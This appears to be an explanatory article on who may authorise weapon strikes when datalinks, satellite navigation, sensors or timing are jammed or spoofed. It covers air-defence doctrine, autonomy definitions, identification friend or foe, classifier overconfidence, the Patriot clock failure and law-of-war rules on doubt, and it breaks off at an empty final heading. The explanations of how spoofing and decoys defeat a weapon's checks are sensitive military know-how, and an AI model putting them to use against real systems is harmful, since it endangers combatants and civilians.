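# Weapon engagement authority when sensors, navigation or timing are jammed

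## What engagement authority is and how jamming affects it

Engagement authority is a commander's or operator's right to order or permit the use of a weapon against a target. Armed forces decide much of this before fighting starts, specifying who may fire, at what, where and on what evidence. Much of that evidence reaches crews and weapons by radio, radar and satellite, and an enemy can interfere with all three.

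A loitering munition circles over an area while it searches for something to strike. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, opens an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, with one flying inside limits that a commander has approved. Suppose its target is a rocket launcher. First the datalink drops, so the operator can no longer watch the camera feed or call off the attack. Then satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and the munition may have drifted out of the approved area. Finally smoke, decoys or electronic attack degrade the sensor picture, and the shape that the software matched to a launcher a minute ago could be a lorry. Nobody has withdrawn the commander's approval, and the battery is running down. May the munition still strike? If not, may it keep tracking the shape, or fly home?

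### The commander's authority and the weapon's permissions

Discussions of weapon engagement under jamming tend to conflate a commander's legal authority, the rules that delegate it, and the weapon's software settings.

Legal authority to fire belongs to people, so jamming doesn't remove it. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) treats engagement authority as vested in a joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in an operation. That officer may delegate the authority to subordinates but still answers for what they do with it. If jamming cuts off a commander's radio, the commander loses the means of exercising control but keeps the same authority and the same liability for the unit's fire.

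Commanders delegate engagement authority through orders and plans. In American air defence, a missile battery has an Army commander, but a separate officer, the area air defence commander, controls its fire and sets its rules of engagement. Plans and airspace orders specify who holds engagement authority in each sector, and may also specify who holds identification authority, the right to declare what a radar track is. A crew can therefore have the right to shoot but still depend on someone else to tell it by radio that a track is hostile.

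How far down engagement authority is delegated depends partly on how urgent the battle is and how hard it is to identify aircraft. When an air battle intensifies, the U.S. Army allows delegation as far down as the leader of a single Avenger team, which operates a vehicle carrying short-range missiles. When identification is constrained, a radar control centre may be the lowest tactical level with engagement authority, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*. An air raid accompanied by jamming creates both conditions, so commanders have reason both to delegate authority and to keep it higher up.

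Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that set when, where, against whom and how force may be used. The U.S. Air Force uses the joint definition, "directives issued by competent military authority" that set the circumstances and limits for starting or continuing combat. ROE reflect both law and politics. For example, a rule might forbid firing across a border, even at a lawful target, because the government does not want a wider war. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) treats self-defence as inherent in all ROE and all weapon control procedures, though the right to defend others may need separate instructions.

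Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions a weapon's software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. For a loitering munition, these actions might include navigating, transmitting, tracking an object, nominating it as a target, recommending an attack and executing one. Engineers and commanders can require different evidence for each action. Tracking may need only a working camera, while a strike may need a confirmed position, a stable match to the target type and a recent message from the operator.

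A permission state can change several times in a minute with no officer involved, and it can differ from what the commander has authorized or would authorize. The software may block a strike that the commander has approved and still wants, or allow one that the commander would forbid on seeing the current picture. Allowing such a strike can lead to what the US military calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack.

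### How certain a crew must be

Positive identification is the degree of certainty about what a target is that the rules require before an attack. They usually require less than proof. The rules card that American land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 required "a reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one.

American doctrine calls the process of reaching that certainty combat identification. The U.S. Air Force divides it into three levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and what its operators intend to do. Crews normally use electronic methods where they can, because these are the fastest and most reliable, but they are also the most exposed to electronic attack. The alternatives are visual recognition and procedural checks, such as whether an aircraft is keeping to an agreed route, which are less practical.

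Air defenders use an order called a weapons control status to adjust how sure a crew must be before it fires. Its three settings have standard meanings across US and allied forces.

Under weapons free, a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. A commander might order this during a massed drone raid, in a sector closed to friendly aircraft. If an approaching track does not reply to the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer, the crew may shoot.

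Under weapons tight, the crew may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. It may not fire on the same silent track until it has more evidence, such as a clear view of a known enemy drone type.

Under weapons hold, the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. A commander might impose it while friendly helicopters, some with damaged radios, are returning through the sector. The crew lets the silent track pass unless it attacks them or a superior orders them to fire.

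Jamming can narrow what a crew may shoot at under weapons tight and widen it under weapons free, even though the order stays the same. Suppose interference blocks the electronic challenge and reply, and nobody can tell friend from foe. Under weapons tight, the crew has fewer targets because it can no longer show that enemy aircraft are hostile. Under weapons free, it has more, because friendly aircraft that would have identified themselves are now unidentified, and the order permits fire at unidentified aircraft.

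### Degrees of autonomy

The usual reference for weapons that make some targeting choices themselves is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The definitions here come from the 2023 text.

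An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is arguably one. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let an operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A familiar example is a gun system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a crew watches and can halt it.

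A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of a given model. The system may track and prioritise targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that the seeker is likely to find only the chosen target.

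The category therefore depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, which can be hard to establish when the link is lost. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2 strike drone, says a human operator controls its precision strikes throughout, which would make it semi-autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating troops without a data connection between operator and munition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that some analysts concluded the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, which STM disputes. An outside observer could not tell from the explosion whether an operator had picked out a convoy and the drone had only finished the attack, as a semi-autonomous weapon would, or whether the drone had found the convoy by itself after losing the link, which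 would make it autonomous.

When jamming cuts the link to an operator-supervised weapon, nobody can stop the weapon until the link returns. It arguably still counts as operator-supervised, because the definition depends on what the designers provided. Policy can prevent some of these shifts in control. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the company's Altius drones need an operator's decision before each attack, although the system could plausibly run the whole sequence alone. A jammed Altius cannot attack if its software enforces that rule, but if only the operating procedure does, whether it can attack depends on what somebody enabled before launch.

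When electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts the connection, most of today's unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to CSIS. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy that manufacturers now sell, "last mile" autonomy, in which onboard targeting takes over when the operator's connection fails. They cite a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones as an example. They argue that weapons with this fallback are often not properly autonomous, since people still control them in ordinary use, but that the capability is there when needed. In terms of permission states, jamming expands what this software may do alone without changing the operator's legal authority.

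### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, alongside software errors and human mistakes, but doesn't define any of them. Jamming, spoofing and decoys work differently from one another, which matters for any rule about engagement authority.

Jamming means drowning out a radio, radar or navigation signal with interference so that a receiver cannot use it. Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals come from some 20,000 kilometres up and arrive extremely faint, so a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. The loss of information is usually obvious because the receiver indicates that it has lost its satellites, the video freezes, or the radar display fills with noise. But weak interference can degrade a position fix before it sets off any warning. Even when the loss is obvious, the cause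 may be unclear, because a hill between a drone and its operator can break the link just as completely as jamming.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A spoofed navigation receiver appears to work normally but reports wrong positions, and there may be no interruption to reveal the problem. An inertial sensor, which measures the weapon's own motion without an outside signal, can expose spoofing because its readings won't match a position that suddenly jumps two kilometres. A false position that drifts slowly from the true one is much harder to catch. An attacker can also jam a receiver until it loses the real signal, then send a false one when it starts to search again.

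A decoy is an object or emission that imitates a real target, such as an inflatable tank, a metal reflector that looks like an aircraft on radar, or a heat source in an empty vehicle. It can mislead a weapon even when the sensor is working correctly. Like spoofing, a decoy gives the weapon more apparent evidence than it should have.

A designer can write a rule that removes the munition's permission to strike whenever navigation fails. Jamming will trigger that rule, but spoofing may not, because every onboard measure shows navigation working. The munition then keeps its full permissions when its evidence is worst. If a rule instead widens permissions after a failure, an enemy or a hill can trigger it just by breaking the link. In both cases the weapon's software responds to what it can measure about its evidence, and those measurements don't establish whether the evidence is true.

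### Three possible answers

Degraded sensing means any loss of quality, whatever the cause, in the information a weapon or crew has about target, position, time or orders. When sensing degrades, should authority to engage shrink, stay the same or grow?

If authority shrinks, the munition is no longer permitted to strike, though it may still be permitted to track the object, relay data or return. A missile crew in the same position might go from weapons free to weapons tight, or have to ask a higher headquarters before each shot.

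If engagement authority stays the same under jamming, the commander's approval at launch still applies. The munition strikes if its remaining sensors still produce the match its instructions require, and the crew keeps fighting under the last order it received.

If engagement authority grows under jamming, decisions pass to the people or software still able to make them. A crew that previously had to call headquarters may fire on its own judgement. The munition's software may select the target launcher itself, a choice the operator made while the link was up.

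The answer may differ between a crew and software, and it may also depend on what has been lost. One munition may have no datalink but a clear view of its target, while another may have a working datalink but a camera obscured by smoke.

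## Four kinds of loss: the link, the target picture, position and time

A strike on the rocket launcher depends on four beliefs: that the commander still wants the attack, that the shape in the camera is a launcher, that the munition and its target are where the software places them, and that the reports supporting the strike are recent and have consistent time stamps. Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute lists communications, sensing, navigation and timing as the things an enemy attacks, and each attack undermines a different belief.

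### The link

When the datalink fails, the munition still has its last order in memory but has no way to determine whether that order still stands. The commander may since have learned that the target launcher is already destroyed, or that friendly troops have reached it. The munition receives no message whether the commander has nothing to add or is trying to cancel the strike over a jammed channel. A designer can have the operator's station send a routine signal every few seconds, so that its absence reveals a broken link, but this doesn't show what the operator would have said.

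This matters more when the facts behind the order change quickly. An order to destroy a bridge will probably still make sense in an hour, but an order to hit a lorry on a public road may be out of date in a minute.

For air defence crews, the link also carries much of the evidence about what a target is. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, describes this dependence in batteries armed with Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence missile. The Air Force wanted aircraft positively identified as hostile before a Patriot fired. The batteries could not do this themselves, so they waited for higher headquarters to tell them. In a large battle, the volume of messages could overload the network and delay the answer even without jamming. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the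 US Secretary of Defense, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with a sometimes weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters.

A crew may also fail to notice the loss. One night in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The data network linking ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, yet investigators found a false belief that it was working properly, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

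### The target picture

The second kind of loss, that of the target picture, makes it less certain that the object is hostile or is of a type the order covers. Radar may still show that something is there, but the crew or the software can no longer identify it.

Friendly aircraft are identified electronically through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator mounted with the radar sends a challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. In the encrypted military modes, the transponder replies only to challenges that carry the right code. An enemy without the key cannot easily produce a valid reply, so a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

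A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Enemy aircraft won't reply, but neither will airliners, which have no military key, or friendly aircraft with broken transponders. Pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they switched their transponders off when they entered enemy airspace because they feared a reply would give away their position. Military users also considered the system of that period easy to jam. The fault can also lie with the shooter. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a 2013 exercise in which a warship's Aegis air defence system could not start on time because the published instructions for starting its new interrogator were wrong.

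The ratio of friends to enemies matters as much as the reliability of the equipment. In Iraq in 2003 the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board rounded to 4,000 friendly for each enemy. Suppose the tracks a crew sees have that ratio, no enemy replies to identification queries, and one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to reply. There are then 40 silent friends for each silent enemy, so the chance that a silent track is hostile is about 2.4%. This illustrates scale and is not an estimate of what the real crews faced, because they had other evidence, such as the distinctive path of a ballistic missile.

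Jamming makes silence even less informative. If one friend in a hundred fails to reply, silence multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 100. If interference blocks replies from half of all friends, silence only doubles those odds. If it blocks all replies, silence doesn't change the odds, and the crew is left with what it already believed. During a massed raid in a sector closed to friendly aircraft, the crew may still have good reason to fire, but only because of the raid and the closure.

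The Office of Technology Assessment judged that, in practice, most shooters would hesitate to fire solely because a reply was missing. Breaking Defense's *Just like Top Gun* (2020) quotes a similar standard for fighter pilots, who need both the absence of a friendly reply and positive evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Mode 5, the newer military version of IFF, adds a last safeguard called Lethal Interrogation. Just before firing, the shooter sends a special challenge that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. DOT&E found that Patriot and Aegis both had trouble using it fully in the 2013 exercise.

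Positive evidence of hostility has to come from sensors that need no cooperation from the target. A high-resolution radar, for example, can compare the pattern of echoes from an aircraft's surfaces with a catalogue of known types. The catalogue has to cover every angle, because an aircraft produces a different pattern from the side than it does head-on. A correct match gives only the type, so it doesn't show whose aircraft it is if both sides have bought the same fighter.

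Cameras on drones and munitions often feed an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to assign a new picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a score z for each class, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The percentages always add up to 100, whatever is in the picture. For example, a classifier with three classes (launcher, lorry and tractor) might give a clear photograph of a launcher scores of 10, 6 and 5, which the formula converts to 98% for launcher. A patch of smoke and wreckage might score −2, −6 and −7. These scores are far lower, perhaps because little in the picture resembles anything the program has learned, but the formula again gives 98% for launcher because it uses only the gaps between scores, which are the same.

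Training does little to prevent this, because it rewards the program for giving the correct label a high percentage on the training pictures but barely constrains its behaviour on very different ones. The 98% means roughly "launcher, assuming it is one of these three". A degraded image often lowers the figure, but a designer can't count on that. A separate check for unfamiliar images helps if testers have tried it on the smoke, glare and lens damage that the munition will encounter.

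With poor sensing, defenders also miss some targets altogether. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated a team of drones defending a site against a swarm. The defenders neutralised 99.9% of the attackers with perfect sensing and 85.6% when detection was uncertain. Every object in the simulated swarm was an enemy, so the drop measures the effect of noisy or missed detections but not of mistaken identity.

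### Position

When a weapon loses satellite navigation, there is less reason to believe it will strike the approved location. Limits drawn on a map, such as the edge of the munition's approved area or a protected zone around a hospital, also become less reliable.

Most guided weapons also carry an inertial navigation system. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed, its gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to work out where the weapon is. The computer sums acceleration to get speed, then sums speed to get distance, and measurement errors accumulate at both steps. A small constant error e in measured acceleration therefore becomes a position error of ½et² after t seconds. An error of 0.006 metres per second squared, about a 1,600th of the pull of gravity, puts the weapon 30 metres off after 100 seconds and 120 metres off after 200. Satellite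 fixes normally correct this drift before it builds up.

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, is less accurate without satellite navigation. The standard kit steers to coordinates and has no camera to recognise the target. Its accuracy is measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point inside which half the bombs land. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* gives a CEP of 5 metres or less with satellite navigation. Without it, the CEP is 30 metres or less for flights of up to 100 seconds.

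Suppose a neighbouring house is 25 metres from the aim point. If misses scatter evenly in all directions in a bell-shaped pattern, the chance that a bomb lands more than r metres from the aim point is 2 raised to the power −(r/CEP)². With a CEP of 5 metres, the chance of a miss of more than 25 metres is about one in 33 million. That figure is very small, but it isn't exact, because real weapons sometimes fail outright. With a CEP of 30 metres, the chance is 62%.

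Under the same pattern, the chance that the bomb lands closer to the house than to its target is about one in 600 with satellite navigation and nearly one in three without it. Jamming therefore leaves the house and the target in similar danger of a direct hit. The comparison understates the danger when satellite navigation works, because the smallest JDAM uses a 500-pound bomb, which threatens people in the open at 25 metres even after a perfect hit. The comparison matters most for sturdy buildings and for weapons with small warheads.

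The gap between accuracy with and without satellite navigation may have widened over time. An older description from the Federation of American Scientists gives a CEP of 13 metres with satellite navigation and the same 30 metres without. Boeing, which makes the kit, now advertises less than 1.7 metres in tests with the full system. A commander used to that performance loses more accuracy when the signal is lost. A loitering munition may circle for half an hour, far longer than 100 seconds and too long to leave the drift uncorrected, so it needs another source of position, such as matching camera images to a stored map.

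### Time

Weapons use time to predict where a moving target will be next and to combine reports from different sensors. If a clock is wrong, reports that appear simultaneous may describe different moments.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

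After the Patriot's radar first detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar then processed only that region of sky, called the range gate. The system treated an object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud and filtered out anything outside it.

The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To make its prediction, the computer had to convert the count into a number with a fractional part, but its 24-bit registers, which held numbers during arithmetic, were too short to store the result exactly. This introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The total error grew with the count, so the range gate moved further from the missile the longer the battery ran.

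| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the Patriot's timing error would put the target outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its timing was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time.

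Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. On 11 February the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy after eight hours. Ten days later the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery that long. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

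Nobody had jammed the battery, and nobody had changed its instructions to intercept ballistic missiles. It had lost the ability to carry them out.

Clock errors can also corrupt an air picture that several radars share. The computer that combines their reports has to project each one to a common moment before it can decide which reports belong to the same aircraft. Suppose one radar's clock is two seconds slow. The computer treats its reports as two seconds older than they are, so it places an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second 500 metres too far forward.

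If the computer treats reports more than 300 metres apart as separate aircraft, one aircraft now appears as two tracks. The IFF reply may attach to only one of them, leaving a duplicate with no reply beside the friendly track. The same error can also merge two aircraft into one track. If an enemy follows 500 metres behind a friendly aircraft, the slow radar's report of the enemy coincides with the correct radar's report of the friend, and the computer may label the enemy friendly or the friend hostile.

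Other faults cause similar confusion. Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown recorded IFF data that did not match the ship's networked radar picture, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

IFF depends on time. In Mode 5, the challenger and the transponder can decode each other's signals only if their clocks agree within a small window, as the US patent *Incorrect time or wrong key indicator* (2021) explains. If an aircraft's clock drifts too far, or somebody loads the wrong time before take-off, its transponder stops answering, and the pilot may not know. The patent proposes a circuit that recognises the general shape of a challenge without decoding it, and warns the pilot if many challenges arrive and the transponder answers few of them. The circuit doesn't help the crew on the ground, who see only a track that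 doesn't reply.

### Decision age

Even with perfect clocks, a decision can rest on old evidence. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, proposes a measure of how old. Each sensor has an age, the time since it made the latest observation that has reached the decision-maker. A rule R lists the combinations of sensors that are enough for a decision. If T is one of those combinations and Δᵢ is the age of sensor i, the decision age is

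Δ(R) = min over T in R of [ max over i in T of Δᵢ ]

A combination of reports is as old as its oldest report, because the evidence is incomplete without it. If more than one combination would satisfy the rule, the decision age is that of the freshest one. Suppose a radar report is 2 seconds old, a camera image 5 seconds old and a scout drone's report 40 seconds old. The decision age is 40 seconds if the rule requires all three, but 5 seconds if it requires the radar and either of the others.

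If n similar sensors each report every P seconds with a delay of d seconds, a rule that requires any k of them has an average decision age of d + Pk/(n+1) seconds. With four sensors, a 10-second interval and a 1-second delay, the average age is 3 seconds if any one sensor is enough and 9 seconds if all four are required. A cautious commander may add checks when the picture is poor to reduce false alarms, but requiring more corroboration also makes the evidence older.

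Monzon Baeza tested the measure on a simulated port with six kinds of sensor. The limit on the age of the evidence was 6.49 seconds, the time a boat at about 30 knots needs to cover 100 metres. The evidence was never older than that when the rule required four of the six sensors, but it was too old 14% of the time when the rule required five and 62% of the time when it required all six.

Losing one of the two cameras raised the failure rate under the five-sensor rule from 14% to 62%, even though the cameras were fast and together held up the decision in only about 2% of cases. With one of the six sensors gone, the rule had to wait for all five that remained, including the slowest. A rule requiring all six could not have produced a decision.

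When brief interruptions left the link to the most influential sensor working only 70% of the time, the average age of the evidence used in decisions rose from 4.2 to 4.8 seconds, but the share of decisions based on evidence older than the limit rose from 14% to 24%. Enemy jamming in short bursts would therefore hardly affect whether a system met a requirement based on the average.

Monzon Baeza suggests that authority delegated to an autonomous or semi-autonomous platform could depend on a maximum decision age, with the age at each decision recorded for later review. The brief suggestion leaves the choice of limit to policymakers. The limit would exclude only outdated evidence, so a spoofed position half a second old would pass. Measuring age also requires accurate time stamps, which clock drift can corrupt without warning when satellite navigation is unavailable.

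### Shared causes

The formula for the average assumes that the sensors' ages are independent. Monzon Baeza does not cover sensors that share a communications link or a processor, although sensors on real weapons share a good deal.

Satellite navigation is the most important case because the same signals supply both position and time. A receiver calculates both from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and military equipment often uses the time to set its clocks. Jamming therefore removes the corrections to both. A position estimate from inertial navigation can be tens of metres out within two minutes, while a good clock may keep adequate time for hours. Spoofing can falsify both position and time immediately.

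Checks that look independent can then fail together. An air defence crew might recognise returning friendly aircraft by whether they answer the IFF challenge and whether they keep to an agreed corridor. If each test wrongly fails one friendly aircraft in a hundred, and the failures are independent, only one in 10,000 fails both. That is an average of less than one among the 4,000 friendly aircraft in the earlier example. But a false satellite signal could put an aircraft outside the corridor and also set its clock wrong, so that its transponder stops answering. If every failure had that common cause, 40 of the 4,000 would fail both tests, and the crew would wrongly treat the two failures as separate evidence against each aircraft.

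Inertial navigation needs a starting position, which usually comes from satellites, so it is not a fully independent check on satellite navigation. The JDAM's 30-metre figure applies only if the aircraft gives the bomb a satellite-quality position at release. If jamming has degraded the aircraft's position estimate, the error may be larger. If an enemy has spoofed the aircraft, the bomb's inertial system starts from the false position and its later readings will be consistent with it, so comparing the two systems on the bomb may not reveal the spoofing.

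## What the law of war requires when a target is uncertain

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has no separate rules for attacks under jamming. A commander whose munition has lost its data link or satellite fix must follow the same rules as one with perfect information. The states that wrote those rules expected uncertainty, and several of the rules deal with it directly.

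### The rules on doubt

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits attacks on civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and on any object that is not a military objective. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature, while a house qualifies only when its location, purpose or use gives it military importance.

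Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as a civilian.

Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using the object for military action.

Article 57(2) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. A commander whose datalink has failed may be unable to call off the attack.

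The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It protects bystanders near a real target, while the rules on doubt and verification guard against striking the wrong one.

Article 52(3) protects a lorry less clearly than a house. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023), West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out that the article's presumption of civilian use leaves out means of transport and communication facilities, because their normal use is not solely civilian. If an object could be either a launcher or a lorry, there may be no presumption that it is civilian, though Article 50(1) does presume that a lorry's driver is. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss consider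 it self-evident that doubt can also bar attacks on objects that Article 52(3) does not cover.

### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) listed the United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran, which often take part in air and missile warfare, among the states that had not joined. They are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

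Distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality are binding as customary law, and the United States accepts both. The duty to verify targets also has strong support as customary law. A 2005 study of that law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists rules on precautions that Sassòli and Quintin describe as substantially identical to those in the treaty.

Lawyers disagree more about whether the rules on doubt are customary law. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, argues in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023) that Article 50(1) reflects custom, and cites a 2004 judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, takes the same view of Article 52(3) in *A Commentary on the Amendments* (Articles of War, 2023). Nasu and Watts think the question is unsettled. States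 seldom publish their targeting practice, and when a party to the treaty gives someone the benefit of the doubt, it is hard to tell whether custom or the treaty is the reason.

The US Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual* said that customary international law contained no presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023, the *Manual* has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. The *Manual* sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out attacks based on mere speculation. It gives the department's view, which other parts of the US government may not share.

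Critics object to the change for opposite reasons. Nasu and Watts argue that the new wording goes further than the treaty, because Article 50(1) applies only once doubt exists, while the *Manual* seems to make civilian status the starting point in every case, and they worry that soldiers will hesitate. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, worries in *What's In a Presumption?*, published in Articles of War, that the presumption may be too easy to overcome. "Good faith" usually describes an honest belief, and a commander can honestly hold a belief that no careful commander would hold.

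### The reasonable commander

When a target is uncertain, courts and military manuals mostly ask what a reasonable commander would have believed. In the 2003 Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that attacking a person is unlawful if the attacker, given the circumstances and the information available, could not reasonably believe that the person was a combatant. A group of experts convened at Harvard to restate the law of air and missile warfare concluded that an attack is barred when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back.

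The test is whether the decision was reasonable given what the commander knew, or should have known, at the time. A strike that hits a clinic is not necessarily a violation if the commander had good grounds to think the building was a headquarters. Similarly, if a false satellite signal leads a munition to the wrong street, a commander who had no reason to suspect spoofing may have acted lawfully. But if three other munitions had already gone astray in the same valley that morning, it is much harder to argue that relying on the navigation display was reasonable.

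States disagree about how much doubt there must be before a person is presumed to be a civilian. The Netherlands applies the presumption when there is "any uncertainty", and Spain has a similar standard. Britain and France require "substantial doubt", and add that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. Under the ICRC's guidance, the standard depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would cause to either side.

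Schmitt also prefers a sliding standard, under which an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target would be more valuable if real, and less when a mistake would do more harm to civilians. Adil Haque, a law professor, accepts a sliding standard only above a minimum. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Haque argues that an attacker must always have a clear preponderance of reliable evidence that the target is military, however valuable it might be. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Haque had already criticised simply balancing military and humanitarian considerations. Corn, in work that Schmitt and Schauss summarise, would accept something like "reasonable suspicion" for apparent military equipment in a conventional war, but would require more before an attack on a civilian building.

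On Corn's scale, the munition above the launcher might be allowed to strike a blurred shape among known enemy positions. Haque's minimum would not allow the strike unless other evidence clearly favoured a launcher over a lorry.

### When jamming prevents verification

"Feasible" in Article 57(2) means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Jamming can make a check impossible, which raises the question of whether the attacker may then do less to verify the target or must wait. Debate on this question has mainly concerned buildings and fighters in civilian clothes in Iraq and Afghanistan, so applying it to jamming takes some extrapolation.

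One argument for asking less under jamming is that the law can't require a commander to consult a camera feed that no longer exists. The *Manual* gives the example of troops under fire, who can make fewer checks because they must respond at once, and Boothby agrees. The ICRC's guidance also ties the standard to the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, and jamming lowers that certainty. If a commander always had to wait for a clear picture, an enemy who could keep it unclear would be safe from lawful attack. Waiting can also get people killed if the launcher is about to fire on a town.

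Haque makes the best case for waiting, arguing that attackers must first do everything feasible to verify the target and then apply the rule of doubt to any remaining uncertainty. Jamming means fewer checks are feasible, and so fewer are required, but it leaves more doubt, which can still bar the attack. The strict Dutch and Spanish standards also support waiting.

Haque's main example is a coalition airstrike in Mosul in September 2015, which destroyed the Razzo family's homes and killed four people. The coalition had 95 minutes of drone footage, spread over three days, which showed men opening a gate for cars. Analysts took them for guards controlling access to an Islamic State site. They saw no weapons, but reasoned that the group usually hid them. Haque points out that opening a gate was just as consistent with a family home, so the footage did nothing to verify the target. Likewise,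 when jamming blocks every reply to an identification challenge, the lack of a reply from a track does nothing to verify it as a target.

Schmitt also requires the attacker to conclude that the target is a military objective, and neither side treats the inability to check as evidence that it is. Jamming can excuse a missing check, but the commander still needs grounds for believing that the target is military. The disagreement is about cases where the evidence is suggestive, no further check is possible and waiting is dangerous. Schmitt would let the danger make up for some of the missing certainty, while Haque would allow this only above a minimum level of certainty.

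Waiting is often feasible for the loitering munition. It has no crew to protect, and losing it when its battery runs out is usually a small military loss compared with the risk of killing a lorry driver. If the launcher is parked and empty, the attack should probably wait on either view. If the launcher is loaded and raised to fire, and the software matched it clearly a minute before the smoke arrived and has tracked it since, even Haque's minimum may be met. Lawyers will disagree about the cases in between, and the treaty doesn't resolve them.

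Governments also influence what is feasible, because they decide how many people and sensors a commander has. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gutted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response mission, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. If such cuts leave a commander with less help in checking targets, the commander may be able to say that more checking was not feasible, but that excuse is weaker for the government that made the cuts.

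### Trumbull's school buses

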